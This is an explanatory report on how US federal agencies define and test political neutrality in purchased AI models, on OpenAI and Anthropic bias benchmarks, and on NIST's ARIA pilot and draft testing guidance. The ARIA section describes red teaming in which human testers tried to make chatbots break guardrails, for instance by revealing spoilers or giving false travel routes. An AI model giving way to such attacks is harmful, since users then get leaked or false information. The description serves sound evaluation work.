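- Ideological neutrality: a model must be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its replies in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into its output, unless the user prompts them or can readily find them.

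The order gives three examples of the problem. One model changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the American Founding Fathers in pictures, and another would not make images celebrating white people's achievements but did so for other races. A third generated the claim that a user should not "misgender" somebody even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. Trump said Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). The order covers only federal purchases and says the government should hesitate to regulate models sold privately.

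The neutrality principle has two parts that call for different evidence. The first concerns how a model behaves, which a tester can observe. The second concerns what developers intended, and a model's replies can show a slant without showing whether it was deliberate. The order also lets vendors meet the principle's transparency part by disclosing documents such as the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. A vendor that openly told its model to favour one party would arguably satisfy the second part while failing the first.

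### What the budget office asked vendors to disclose

*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) tells agencies how to apply the order. Russell Vought, who directs the Office of Management and Budget, issued the memo, known as M-26-04, on 11 December 2025. It repeats the two principles almost word for word but omits "such as DEI". It defines a large language model, but not "truthful", "neutral" or "dogma".

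Agencies must ask every vendor for an acceptable use policy, resources for users, a way to report replies that violate the principles, and a document summarizing the model, system or data. An ordinary email inbox would satisfy the reporting requirement. The summary documents often include benchmark scores, but the minimum requirements don't include a neutrality test.

An agency can ask for more if its planned use calls for it, for instance because the public will use the model. The additional information can include:

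- system prompts, content filters, and training decisions that affect accuracy
- training done abroad, and changes made to comply with foreign regulations
- the vendor's own bias evaluations and how it ran them
- scores for bias, helpfulness, honesty or accuracy on ambiguous and straightforward questions
- any changes that a reseller made to another company's model

The memo mentions testing "prompt pairs for politically-oriented topics", but only as an example. It doesn't name a benchmark or set a passing score. Each agency judges whether a model complies, mostly from the vendor's documents.

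This leaves room for common sense. Vought points out that truth-seeking will probably matter more than neutrality in a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents. But two agencies could read the same documents and reach opposite conclusions about the same model, with serious consequences for the vendor. Agencies are supposed to make the disclosure requirements a condition of eligibility and payment, so they can end a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. Under the executive order, the vendor then pays the cost of taking the model out of service.

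Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures. The memo expires after two years unless the budget office extends it. It is not binding for national security systems, but Vought encourages agencies to apply it to them too.

### How two agencies rewrote the principle

The Department of Energy issued its version of the rule in May 2026. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) requires that a system not "systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint" by default. The clause defines neutrality without reference to the developer's intentions, so neutrality becomes a pattern in the replies that a test could detect. This also makes the duty stricter, since a vendor can now violate it by accident.

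Contractors must test for ideological, demographic and viewpoint bias, using pairs of prompts and ambiguous questions "where feasible". They must recheck compliance every year and give the department a summary if it asks. If they don't fix a violation, the department can withhold payment, suspend parts of the system, record the failure in their performance history or terminate the contract. The clause does not yet apply to the department's management and operating contracts, because the policy is difficult to apply to research.

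The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the government, went through three versions of its clause. The first, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), was a draft from March. It required "commercial efforts" to follow the principles and dropped the exception for judgements that a user had prompted or could readily find. It also let the government run automated tests on a contractor's system at any time, using its own benchmarks, which it did not have to reveal.

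The June draft was stricter about neutrality, according to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026). Contractors now had to "ensure" compliance, and the government would have to reveal its benchmarks only if it cited biased AI as a reason for acting against a contractor. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reported that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to the draft. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, and three other organisations asked GSA to remove the "ill-defined" principles.

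GSA largely did so. According to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), the final clause drops the ban on partisan or ideological judgements.

| Version | What it says about neutrality | Strength of the duty | Who tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, July 2025 | No manipulation for "dogmas such as DEI"; no intentional partisan judgements unless prompted or easy to find | Agencies may buy only models that follow the principles | Not specified |
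| Budget office memo, December 2025 | The same, without "such as DEI" | Each agency decides whether a model complies | The vendor, if the agency asks for results |
| GSA's first draft, March 2026 | Names DEI again; drops the exception for prompted or accessible judgements | "Commercial efforts" | The government, with undisclosed benchmarks |
| Energy clause, May 2026 | No systematic favour towards any party, ideology or viewpoint by default | The contractor must comply | The vendor, with yearly checks |
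| GSA's second draft, June 2026 | No manipulation for "ideological dogma" in general | The contractor must "ensure" compliance | The government, with benchmarks disclosed only if used against the contractor |
| GSA's final clause, October 2026 | No neutrality rule, but documents on the "unbiased AI principles" on request | "Reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity | The government |

GSA removed most of the neutrality principle from the final clause, so contractors no longer have a written duty under it to be neutral. But the government kept the right to run automated assessments, including for "unsolicited ideological content", which lets it measure something close to neutrality. It can also suspend the model at any time.

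The final clause took effect on 19 October 2026. It covers contracts in which the government buys a language model, or a product that includes one as a material feature, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. GSA planned to add the clause to its large catalogue of standing contracts in November, and a formal rulemaking will follow.

In March 2026, GSA also signed an agreement with NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which develops ways to measure leading AI models. CAISI will help agencies evaluate models on USAi, GSA's platform for trying out and buying AI. MeriTalk's *GSA NIST Launch AI Evaluation Standards Partnership* reports that CAISI will select and interpret the benchmarks. NIST's announcement, *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026), mentions "performance, security, and functionality" in real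 work, but not truth-seeking or neutrality. The agreement could give agencies better evidence about whether a model does its job, but it may do little to establish whether a model is politically neutral.

### "Responsible AI" at the Pentagon

The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, went further than the executive order required. On 9 January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth signed an AI strategy memo headed "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance". The memo (Department of War, 2026) is mostly about speed. It sets up seven leading projects, tells the department to have new commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, and creates a board that meets monthly and can waive non-statutory requirements. It lists test and evaluation among possible "blockers" and states that moving too slowly is a greater risk than "imperfect alignment".

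In a section called "Clarifying 'Responsible AI'", subtitled "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", Hegseth wrote that DEI and "social ideology" had no place in the department. The department must not use models whose ideological "tuning" interferes with "objectively truthful responses", and it must use models without usage policies that could limit lawful military applications.

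Hegseth then gave the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office 90 days to establish benchmarks for "model objectivity" as a primary criterion for buying models. He gave the department's purchasing chief 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. He also ordered the digital office to bring all existing AI policy guidance into line with the memo.

In a speech that month, Hegseth said that "gone are the days of equitable AI". Lopez, in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, quotes his new definition of responsible AI as "objectively truthful AI capabilities", used securely and lawfully. The 2020 principle had been about how staff behaved, so Hegseth shifted the focus from people to software, much as Promptfoo's tests had done. Testing a model's replies suits the new definition better than the old one, because the new one is largely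 about replies. The new definition leaves out who is responsible when someone uses a truthful model carelessly.

The memo also combines two separate requirements under one heading. A model that refuses to help plan a strike has not said anything false, so the refusal is poor evidence that it lacks objectivity. If the department's benchmark counted refusals as failures, it would partly measure whether a model obeys.

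The benchmarks were due by 9 April 2026, but there is no public sign that the department has released them. It may have written them for internal use. ExecutiveGov reported in early 2026 that the department and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence were looking for a tool that could connect to AI models and measure them against benchmarks. Such a tool could run an objectivity test, but someone would still have to write the questions and decide which answers are right.

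That would be hard for some military uses. R Street Institute's *Tech leader* asks what objectivity means when a model assesses an adversary's intentions or recommends which targets to hit first. A model's count of tanks in a photograph can be right or wrong. Predictions that a neighbour will attack within a month can also be scored, but only later and over many cases. Which target matters most depends on what a commander wants to achieve, so an answer key for ranking targets would have to include somebody's priorities.

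### How developers test for neutrality

OpenAI and Anthropic both published tests of political bias shortly before the budget office's memo. OpenAI described its method in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* in October 2025. It wrote about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with five versions of each question, from emotionally charged liberal wording through neutral wording to emotionally charged conservative wording. A version of GPT-5 graded the replies for five faults:

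- expressing political opinions as the model's own
- covering only one side of an issue
- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's political slant
- refusing a political question without good reason

Each reply received a score from 0 (no bias) to 1. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Charged liberal prompts affected the models more than charged conservative ones. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's replies in real use showed any sign of political bias. That figure depends partly on how rarely people ask about politics, so it doesn't show how often political answers are biased.

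Anthropic released *Measuring political bias in Claude* in November 2025. Its test has 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair contains two requests for the same kind of work, such as an essay, analysis, story or joke, from opposing political positions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged each pair of replies on whether the tested model had helped equally with both requests, whether it had acknowledged opposing views, and whether it had refused.

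| Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 | 66% |

Newer models have replaced most of these, but the results still show how much a ranking depends on what the tester measures. Llama 4 came last for even-handedness, yet it acknowledged opposing views in 31% of its replies, compared with 28% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The differences at the top are also small. If the pairs were independent, the margin of error on a score of 95% would be about 1.2 percentage points. But each topic has nine pairs, so they are probably not independent and the true margin is likely wider.

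### One pair of prompts

Equal treatment can conflict with accuracy. Take this invented pair about energy:

- "Explain why nuclear power has killed more people than coal, per unit of electricity."
- "Explain why coal has killed more people than nuclear power, per unit of electricity."

Our World in Data estimates that coal causes about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour, mostly from air pollution, and nuclear power about 0.03, including deaths from Chernobyl and Fukushima. A truthful model would reject the premise of the first prompt and might answer the second with a full explanation. A grader comparing the two replies for depth, evidence and willingness to help could easily call them uneven, but might pass a model that wrote two equally confident explanations, one of them false.

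The second model would break the truth-seeking principle. The first might break the Energy Department's neutrality clause, which bars a system's default replies from "disadvantaging" any viewpoint. The executive order handles this case a little better, because it bans manipulation in favour of "dogmas" rather than all unequal treatment of views.

A tester can avoid the conflict by asking about values. For example, a model can argue well both for and against subsidising nuclear power without saying anything false. But many political arguments mix facts with values. Suppose 5% of Anthropic's 1,350 prompt pairs, about 68, had one false side, and the grader marked all truthful replies to those pairs as uneven. A perfectly truthful model could then score no higher than 95%, which would rank it below two of the models in the table.

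Graders can follow instructions to allow for factual differences, but they must then decide which claims are settled, and partisans often disagree about that.

### Disputes over the tests

The order's critics object first that neutrality has no agreed meaning. *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) quotes Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, who said that "ideological content could mean very different things to different people" and might become code for content the government dislikes. The order gives some grounds for this worry. The only dogma it names is DEI, which conservatives oppose, and its account of DEI includes concepts that researchers also study, such as "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism". Officials might therefore disagree about whether a model that summarised this research accurately was being truthful or ideological.

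The policy's supporters can reply that the government specifies what it wants in every other product it buys, and that civil servants shouldn't have to use a tool with a hidden political slant. The Pentagon alone is offering commercial models to three million people. The principle's general wording would also cover a model that leaned right, and the budget office left out the reference to DEI. McSherry agrees that agencies should test for bias, and objects mainly to requirements that contractors and the public can't understand.

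Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, welcomed GSA's removal of most of the principles, calling the requirement technically and contractually unworkable. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks the final clause leaves less room for political misuse, but warns that an official could still use words like "objectivity" to pressure a vendor.

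Another objection is that the grader has absorbed political views from its own training. Anthropic checked a sample of Claude's grades against other models. GPT-5 agreed with Claude 92% of the time, while human raters agreed with each other 85% of the time. This is good evidence that the grading is consistent, but weaker evidence that it is neutral, because models trained on similar text could share a slant.

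Asking people from both parties avoids part of this problem. In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations*, Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) had about 10,000 Americans compare answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. Respondents, including many Democrats, thought nearly all the leading models leaned left. They rated OpenAI's models the most slanted and Google's the least. That agrees with Anthropic's results for Google, but respondents ranked xAI, which makes Grok, second for left-leaning slant, while Grok 4 came second for even-handedness in Anthropic's test. The two studies used different versions of Grok, and they fit different definitions of neutrality, since one measured readers' impressions of individual answers and the other measured whether a model helps equally with two opposite requests.

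Promptfoo, which OpenAI later bought, produced a different ranking in July 2025. It asked four models to agree or disagree with 2,500 political statements. All four were left of centre, with Claude Opus 4 and Grok 4 closest to neutral. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most even-handed model in Anthropic's test, was further left than both. Both results may be right, because a model can lean left when asked for its own opinion and still write equally good essays for either side. If an agency asks only for "bias evaluations", a vendor could submit whichever kind makes its model look better.

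The main problem with letting developers test their own models is that the tests could favour those models without anyone intending it. Anthropic's choice of topics, prompts and grader could all favour Claude in this way. But Anthropic ranked two competitors above its own models, and it published its code and prompts, so others can change the grader and run the test again. OpenAI's headline results covered only its own models, so buyers can't use them to compare OpenAI's models with competitors'.

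If the government ran its own tests, it would remove the vendor's conflict of interest but introduce another, because an administration would be judging whether a model's answers about its own policies were neutral. Keeping the questions secret stops companies from training their models to pass, but also from showing that a question was unfair, unless the government has to disclose its evidence. GSA's June draft would have required the government to disclose its evidence when it acted against a contractor over bias. A government could also publish its grading rules and some sample questions while keeping the rest secret, so that both parties could check the rules before any vendor lost a contract.

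## NIST's ARIA pilot: measuring "valid and reliable" in three ways

Models' rankings for political neutrality changed with the method of testing. Readers can see this kind of difference in a pilot by NIST, whose staff tested chatbots in three ways and published the separate results along with the total. The pilot belongs to Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), a research programme that NIST announced in June 2024, according to its *ARIA Program Overview*. It scored the chatbots on one quality from NIST's risk framework, being "valid and reliable".

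*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports that five organisations submitted seven applications. In the appendices to the pilot report, NIST (2025) gives example scores for three of them: a travel planner, a guide to television series and a meal planner. Each had a guardrail, which in ARIA means a rule about what the application may tell a user and what it must withhold. An application breaks the rule if it releases prohibited content or withholds permitted content, so a television guide that refused to discuss television would also break it.

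NIST tested the applications at three levels:

- Model testing used scripted prompts. The script had eight prompts for the meal planner, five for the travel planner and three for the television guide.
- In red teaming, people tried to make an application break its guardrails.
- In field testing, ordinary users planned a meal or a trip of their own, or read up on a series, and chatted until they felt they had what they needed.

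Annotators then answered a fixed list of questions about the conversations. The adversarial testers and the ordinary users also filled in questionnaires about their own sessions. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025), a paper by members of the NIST team, reports that people made all the judgements behind the published scores. Promptfoo, OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, use language models as graders.

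### Spoilers for secrets, recipes for bias

ARIA builds its scenarios around proxies for key risks of language models, according to AFCEA, which interviewed the programme's lead. NIST told its adversarial testers what each scenario stood for.

| Scenario | What ordinary users did | What adversarial testers tried to cause | What it stands in for |
|---|---|---|---|
| TV Spoilers | Asked about a series without wanting to learn its twists | Spoilers, or a refusal to share harmless information | Protecting private, proprietary or dangerous information |
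| Meal Planner | Planned a meal around their diet or preferences | Recipes with forbidden ingredients, or a refusal to share food information | Risks of personalisation, such as harmful bias |
| Pathfinder | Planned a trip | False travel information, such as a driving route from San Diego to Honolulu | Stating falsehoods confidently |

Stand-ins let members of the public attack a chatbot without handling anyone's medical records or learning how to make a nerve agent. But success at the stand-in may not carry over to the real risk.

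Pathfinder hardly needs that assumption, since a made-up ferry service is itself a confident falsehood. The television scenario imitates its target reasonably well, because the application has to withhold something it knows and still be helpful. But the viewer sets the limit, as in a scripted prompt that asks for the plot of *Friends* with no spoilers beyond the 22nd episode of season 4. A hospital's chatbot has to work out whether the person asking is entitled to the record, and that person may be lying. Developers also train models specifically to refuse requests for weapons instructions, so an application could give away spoilers but still refuse to explain how to make explosives.

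The meal planner is the weakest of the three stand-ins. It fails when it ignores a need the user has stated, for instance by putting flour in a recipe for someone with coeliac disease. But harmful bias often occurs when a system takes account of something about a person that should make no difference. The scripted prompts concern vegetarians, a $50 budget, eight guests, nut allergies, raw food, coeliac disease and a missing cheese, and none mentions sex, race or age.

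One could check the link by running the meal scenario and a direct test of bias on the same 20 applications, to see whether the same ones do badly on both. Greenberg and colleagues list formal validation of the scoring method as future work. Until someone does it, a good result on the meal planner isn't evidence about bias. NIST avoided the worst of this problem by reporting the scores as "validity and reliability" risk rather than as privacy or fairness.

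### The meal planner's score, step by step

The scores come from the Contextual Robustness Index (CoRIx), which runs from 0 to 10, with higher scores meaning more risk. A system is contextually robust if it maintains its performance across a variety of real settings and user expectations. NIST calculates the index with a measurement tree, a branching diagram in which individual answers are at the bottom and each point above summarises the points below it.

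For the meal planner's scripted tests, annotators' answers to five questions went into the score. The results were 9.00 for basic functionality, 7.00 for the quality of the response, 5.33 for guardrail violations, 4.24 for out-of-date information and 5.95 for another question about usefulness. Their average is

$$\frac{9.00 + 7.00 + 5.33 + 4.24 + 5.95}{5} = 6.30$$

For the other two levels, NIST averaged the annotators' score with the testers' own.

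| Type of test | Annotators' score | Testers' own score | Score for the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted prompts | 6.30 | None | 6.30 |
| Adversarial testers | 3.74 | 3.05 | 3.39 |
| Ordinary users | 3.56 | 2.03 | 2.80 |

The meal planner's total was 6.30, the same as its score on the scripted prompts. Greenberg and colleagues explain that the total, at the top of the tree, is the highest of the three levels' scores. Lower down, the tree uses averages, except for some of the field-test data, where it uses the median (the middle value). The published figures fit these rules. If NIST had averaged the three levels, the total would have been about 4.16, and the median would have given 3.39.

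A good argument for taking the highest risk score is that good results in one kind of test then can't cancel out bad results in another, as they do when someone averages COMPL-AI's scores. A planner that gives dangerous advice to people with allergies shouldn't earn a better total because most users have no allergies.

But a maximum ignores the lower scores. The meal planner's developers could have cut the adversarial score from 3.39 to zero without changing the overall score. Random error also tends to push a maximum upward. If three tests all measured a true risk of 4, each with an independent error whose standard deviation was about 1 point, the highest of the three would average about 4.85. This matters here because, as Greenberg and colleagues point out, the scripted scores came from small samples.

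They suggest three possible reasons why the annotators' view of the scripted tests differed from the users' view of their own sessions. Users may have missed faults that annotators noticed, the model may handle single automated prompts badly, or the scripted prompts may not resemble the way people plan meals.

Annotators judged the scripted conversations to be much worse even on the five questions they answered at all three levels. Averaging only those questions gives 6.30 for the scripted prompts, 3.41 for the adversarial testers and 2.84 for the ordinary users, so the extra questions NIST used for the adversarial and user tests don't explain the gap. The scripted and user results could both be right, since the script includes questions about coeliac disease and nut allergies whether or not any of the ordinary users had them. A planner that is poor at special diets would then do badly on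 the script but satisfy most of the public.

### Lukewarm viewers

A different type of test determined the total for each of the three applications. NIST warns that comparing the applications is not meaningful because each had a different task, so the table below supports comparisons only within a row.

| Application | Scripted prompts | Adversarial testers | Ordinary users | Total (highest) | Average of the three |
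|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 | 1.99 |
| Television guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 | 3.38 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 | 4.16 |

If NIST had run only scripted tests, as many benchmark makers do, the television guide would have scored 2.29 instead of 4.29. The meal planner's score would have been the same, and NIST would have missed most of the risk that adversarial testers found in the travel planner.

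The television guide's total also depended on NIST's use of a median further down the tree. Ordinary users scored the guide 5.00 each for being unhelpful, incomplete and dissatisfying, 1.67 for inaccuracy and 0.0 for revealing spoilers. They answered the first three questions on a seven-point scale, whose midpoint corresponds to 5.00 on the index, so the typical user was lukewarm. NIST combined the median of the five scores, 5.00, with the annotators' 3.58 to get 4.29. If it had used the mean, 3.33, the score for ordinary users would have been about 3.46, and the adversarial testers' 3.55 would have become the total.

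Strangely for a scenario about keeping secrets, users' middling opinions of the guide's helpfulness raised its score more than any leak did. The 0.0 for spoilers isn't entirely reassuring either, because annotators gave the ordinary users' sessions 3.26 for guardrail violations. Someone who has never seen a series may not recognise a spoiler, and the annotators also counted cases where the guide withheld something harmless.

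### Questions chosen after the tests

NIST matched its questions to "valid and reliable" only after testing had finished, a step it calls a crosswalk. The usual order, which Wallach and colleagues recommend, is to define the construct first and then write questions that cover it. Because NIST had already collected the answers, it could only choose among its existing questions and could not measure any part of the construct they didn't cover.

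Choosing questions late also gives testers room to pick those that produce a convenient result, even without meaning to. Nothing suggests that NIST did this, but its choices weren't obvious. The index uses five of the 13 rated questions in the questionnaire for ordinary users. It leaves out whether users agreed with the statement "I can rely on the application." There may be a good reason for this, since people can rely on a chatbot that is wrong, but the omission would be easier to accept if NIST had explained it before anybody saw the answers.

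The score is also named for both validity and reliability, but in practice the pilot mostly measured validity. The pilot defined validity as how far an application's output met the requirements for its intended use, and most of the questions fit that definition. NIST's glossary has no entry for reliability, but Greenberg and colleagues quote an international standard that defines it as performing as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. A direct test of reliability would repeat the same requests over days or weeks and count the failures, whereas the index combines judgements of individual conversations.

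Matching questions to a construct afterwards can also give them odd weights. The adversarial testers' main job was to break the guardrails. For the meal planner, the annotators' judgement of whether the testers had succeeded counted for a sixteenth of the adversarial score, because it was one of eight questions that together made up half of it. The testers' own rating of whether the replies were relevant and their report of how many attacks had worked counted for a quarter each. NIST says it will explore weighting the questions differently, and plans to match them to constructs while it designs the next evaluation.

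### How often annotators saw a violation

Seven annotators made 1,582 sets of judgements on 508 conversations across the pilot. Four of the annotators assessed risk, which included deciding whether an application had broken its guardrail. The counts suggest that this decision was not a simple matter of fact.

| Was the guardrail violated? | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 185 | 49 |
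| No | 445 | 218 |
| Unable to determine | 111 | Not listed |
| No answer, because of the reply to an earlier question | 223 | Not listed |

In this kind of work, calibration usually means that annotators compare notes and agree on how to read the rules. Annotators found a violation in 29% of the cases where they gave a definite answer before calibration, and in 18% afterwards. They answered "unable to determine" in 15% of the 741 times they reached the question before calibration.

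The counts don't directly measure disagreement, which would require the share of conversations on which two annotators gave the same answer. They also don't show that annotators changed their minds, because the 267 calibrated answers may cover a different mix of conversations from the original 964. Still, anyone who quoted a violation rate from this pilot would have to say whether it came from the original or the calibrated answers. The difference between the two rates is larger than many of the differences between models that developers advertise.

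Human graders can notice that a recipe is unappetising or that a route makes no sense, which a fixed rule may miss. But they need a shared definition of a violation as much as a language model does. With only four people assessing risk, one unusually strict annotator could shift the results.

### A small trial of one quality

According to Greenberg and colleagues, the published scores are based on questionnaires from 19 ordinary users and 51 adversarial testers, and on 196 annotated sessions. Even if all 19 ordinary users had tried the same application, there would have been a 38% chance that none of them encountered a fault affecting one user in 20. The index doesn't yet include a margin of error, which is one reason the NIST team declined to rank the models.

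Some questions had very little data. Annotators made only 65 sets of judgements about the content of replies, including whether it was superfluous. The three applications scored 7.41, 7.42 and 7.42 on superfluous content in ordinary users' sessions. Travel advice, plot summaries and recipes are unlikely to be almost equally padded, so the scores probably reflect the annotators or the scoring method more than any one application. Even so, this was the highest-scoring question in the field tests of all three.

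The pilot also covered less of the framework than NIST had first outlined. An example of the index's output in NIST's overview lists safety, fairness and accessibility alongside "valid and reliable", but the published scores cover only "valid and reliable". NIST said in 2024 that organisations submitting systems would have to document their governance processes as well as their models and guardrails, but the index uses only testers' and annotators' answers, so the scores don't include the organisations' own conduct.

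That omission does less harm here than in Promptfoo's tests of responsibility. Validity and reliability are qualities of a system, so watching the system work is a sensible way to assess them, and NIST watched real people use it. The pilot gives good evidence that the method is workable and that the choice of test can change a score greatly. It gives much weaker evidence about the three applications, and it can't show which of the three types of test comes closest to ordinary use over months.

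Mark Przybocki, who heads the NIST division responsible for ARIA, said that a single number is "often insufficient" to describe an AI system's performance, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*. The index still has a single number at the top, and a busy buyer may read only that. But NIST also published the underlying figures, so anyone can see that the television guide's 4.29 came from lukewarm users and recalculate the score by another rule.

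ARIA is not a certification scheme, and NIST says it did not design the programme for oversight or reporting. GovCIO Media & Research reports that NIST expects later versions to let agencies and industries adjust the scores to the risks they are willing to accept. That would suit a hospital and a streaming service better than one common scale, but their scores would be harder to compare.

Since the pilot, the programme has moved towards helping others run similar evaluations. Greenberg and colleagues released their code for building measurement trees, and on 18 September 2026 NIST published the *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual*, which sets out the components of an ARIA-style evaluation of an AI application. The programme's resources page, NIST's *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI*, lists material only from the first pilot.

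## NIST's draft guidance on how to test AI

In the ARIA pilot, NIST chose the questions and ran the tests itself. But companies, public agencies and specialist firms do most AI testing, and since July 2025 NIST has published several nonbinding documents on how they should do it. The documents cover vocabulary, procedure and statistics, but NIST leaves each tester to decide what a system should do well and how well it must do it. The table compares four of the documents.

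| Document | What NIST sets out | What it leaves to the tester | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outline of a standard on test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), July 2025 | Meanings of the main terms; how to organise the work | Objectives, requirements and methods | Outline; NIST is drafting the full text |
| AI 800-2, January 2026 | Steps for running an automated benchmark and reporting the results | The objective and the benchmark | Draft; comments closed on 31 March 2026 |
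| AI 800-3, February 2026 | Ways to calculate accuracy and its margin of error | Which kind of accuracy to report | Published report |
| AI 200-2, August 2026 | Four stages for designing an assessment | Objectives, tests and the final judgement | Draft; comments closed on 6 October 2026 |

NIST does not appear to have published a final version of either draft. In a November bulletin, NIST (2026) replaced "AI" with "SI", for "super intelligence", so later versions may have different names.

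### Testing as one kind of evaluation

NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025) treats testing as one kind of evaluation. Evaluation means using a documented method to determine how far something meets a set of criteria, with or without numbers. Testing also requires a repeatable procedure and a characteristic that has already been made measurable. For example, counting how many questions from a fixed set a chatbot answers correctly is a test, while interviewing the chatbot's users is not, though it can be part of an evaluation.

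Verification and validation are evaluations with particular goals. Verification checks whether a product meets its specification, and validation checks whether it meets the needs of its intended use. Suppose a housing office orders a chatbot that replies within three seconds and correctly explains the office's 40 forms. The supplier can verify both without speaking to a tenant, but the chatbot will still fail validation if most tenants write in about broken boilers.

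Validation therefore requires knowledge of the user and the setting. NIST points out that developers understand their model but are unlikely to know how resellers and customers will use it, while customers know what they need but lack the developers' technical insight. A vendor's ready-made scan can help verify a system, but it can't validate the system by itself.

NIST also accepts that some requirements "cannot be operationalized sufficiently for verification, or turned into testable criteria", even though vendors have made lists of tests from its framework. It adds that TEVV methods may never fully address some heavily debated aims, including some about ethical behaviour.

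Testers can still evaluate such aims without breaking them down completely. In NIST's example, a tester could split user satisfaction into detailed measures that software can collect, or leave it abstract and ask users about it in a survey. The detailed measures might include the time users take to finish a task, which anyone can measure again but is weak evidence of whether users were happy. The survey keeps more of the ordinary meaning of satisfaction, but it tends to cost more and give less precise results.

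A bad definition can spoil the findings even if the testing is done well. If an organisation promises that a system is secure but defines security as a property of the model alone, its results will leave out the servers and networks around the model. NIST wants reports to explain what the testers could and couldn't measure, and why they prioritised one objective over another.

### Choosing an objective and a benchmark

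AI 800-2 applies to automated benchmarks for language models and AI agents. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft has three parts: defining objectives and selecting benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST says these benchmarks can't meet every objective, but may be particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or money.

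In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a guide that builds on the draft. The network consists of government AI institutes from nine countries, including the US, and the EU. The guide sets out the early steps for outside evaluators. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes it as the network's first guidance on best practice.

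They begin with the reason for testing. One of the network's examples is hiring software, where a business might care most about finding every strong candidate (recall) or about keeping weak ones off the shortlist (precision). Suppose 20 of 100 applicants are strong. One tool shortlists 40 people, including 19 of the strong ones, so its recall is 95% and its precision is 47.5%. Another shortlists 15 people, including 14 of the strong ones, so its recall is 70% and its precision is 93%. Which tool is better depends on what the employer wants, and neither recall nor precision shows whether a tool treats men and women alike.

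The evaluator then defines the construct precisely, lists what the definition leaves out, and measures any distinct components separately. They look for a benchmark only after these steps. For each candidate, they write down what its makers say it measures, read some of the items, and decide whether it measures the construct directly, measures something related, or predicts an outcome of interest. They also check its difficulty, the number and variety of its questions, its cost, and the risk that models have seen the answers in training.

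A benchmark of nursing exam questions would be a poor test of a tool that shortlists nurses, because it measures what the model knows about nursing rather than how well it judges applicants. A benchmark built from old applications by nurses whose later performance is on record would be better. But a hospital has such records only for the people it hired, so the benchmark couldn't show how many good nurses the tool would turn away.

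The network warns that deciding to automate can distort the choice of what to measure, by pushing evaluators towards qualities that a machine can score easily, and so towards proxies for what they care about. It therefore recommends treating automation as a separate decision and checking automated grades against human judgements on a representative sample. This check would catch a grader that misreads replies but not a test that measures the wrong quality, because people and software can agree perfectly on whether a chatbot used an insult even when insults are the wrong thing to count.

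The network's guide has more advice than NIST's draft on getting a model's best performance, but it doesn't cover how to interpret results. NIST's draft does, with practices on statistics, sharing data and qualifying claims. The guide also leaves out "propensity evaluations", which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. Many tests of fairness and political neutrality do this, so the guide is less useful for testing principles than for testing skills.

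NIST plans guidelines on other types of evaluation. On 24 November, it began seeking comments on its latest draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift is how much AI improves a person's ability to do something, compared with alternatives such as searching the internet.

### A trial with house recommendations

The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), an American civil rights group, tried out AI 800-2 on several language models that recommended houses to buyers. It looked for racial bias and for steering, which means guiding buyers towards or away from neighbourhoods because of their race. NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) reports that the "highest-stakes decisions" came in the first part of the guidance, on what to measure and why. Testers who leave discrimination out at that point can follow every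 later step well and still miss it.

Suppose a tester measures whether a model recommends houses that match the buyer's budget and the number of bedrooms they want, and the model scores 97%. The model could get that score while sending Black buyers to one side of town and white buyers to the other, provided both sides have affordable three-bedroom houses.

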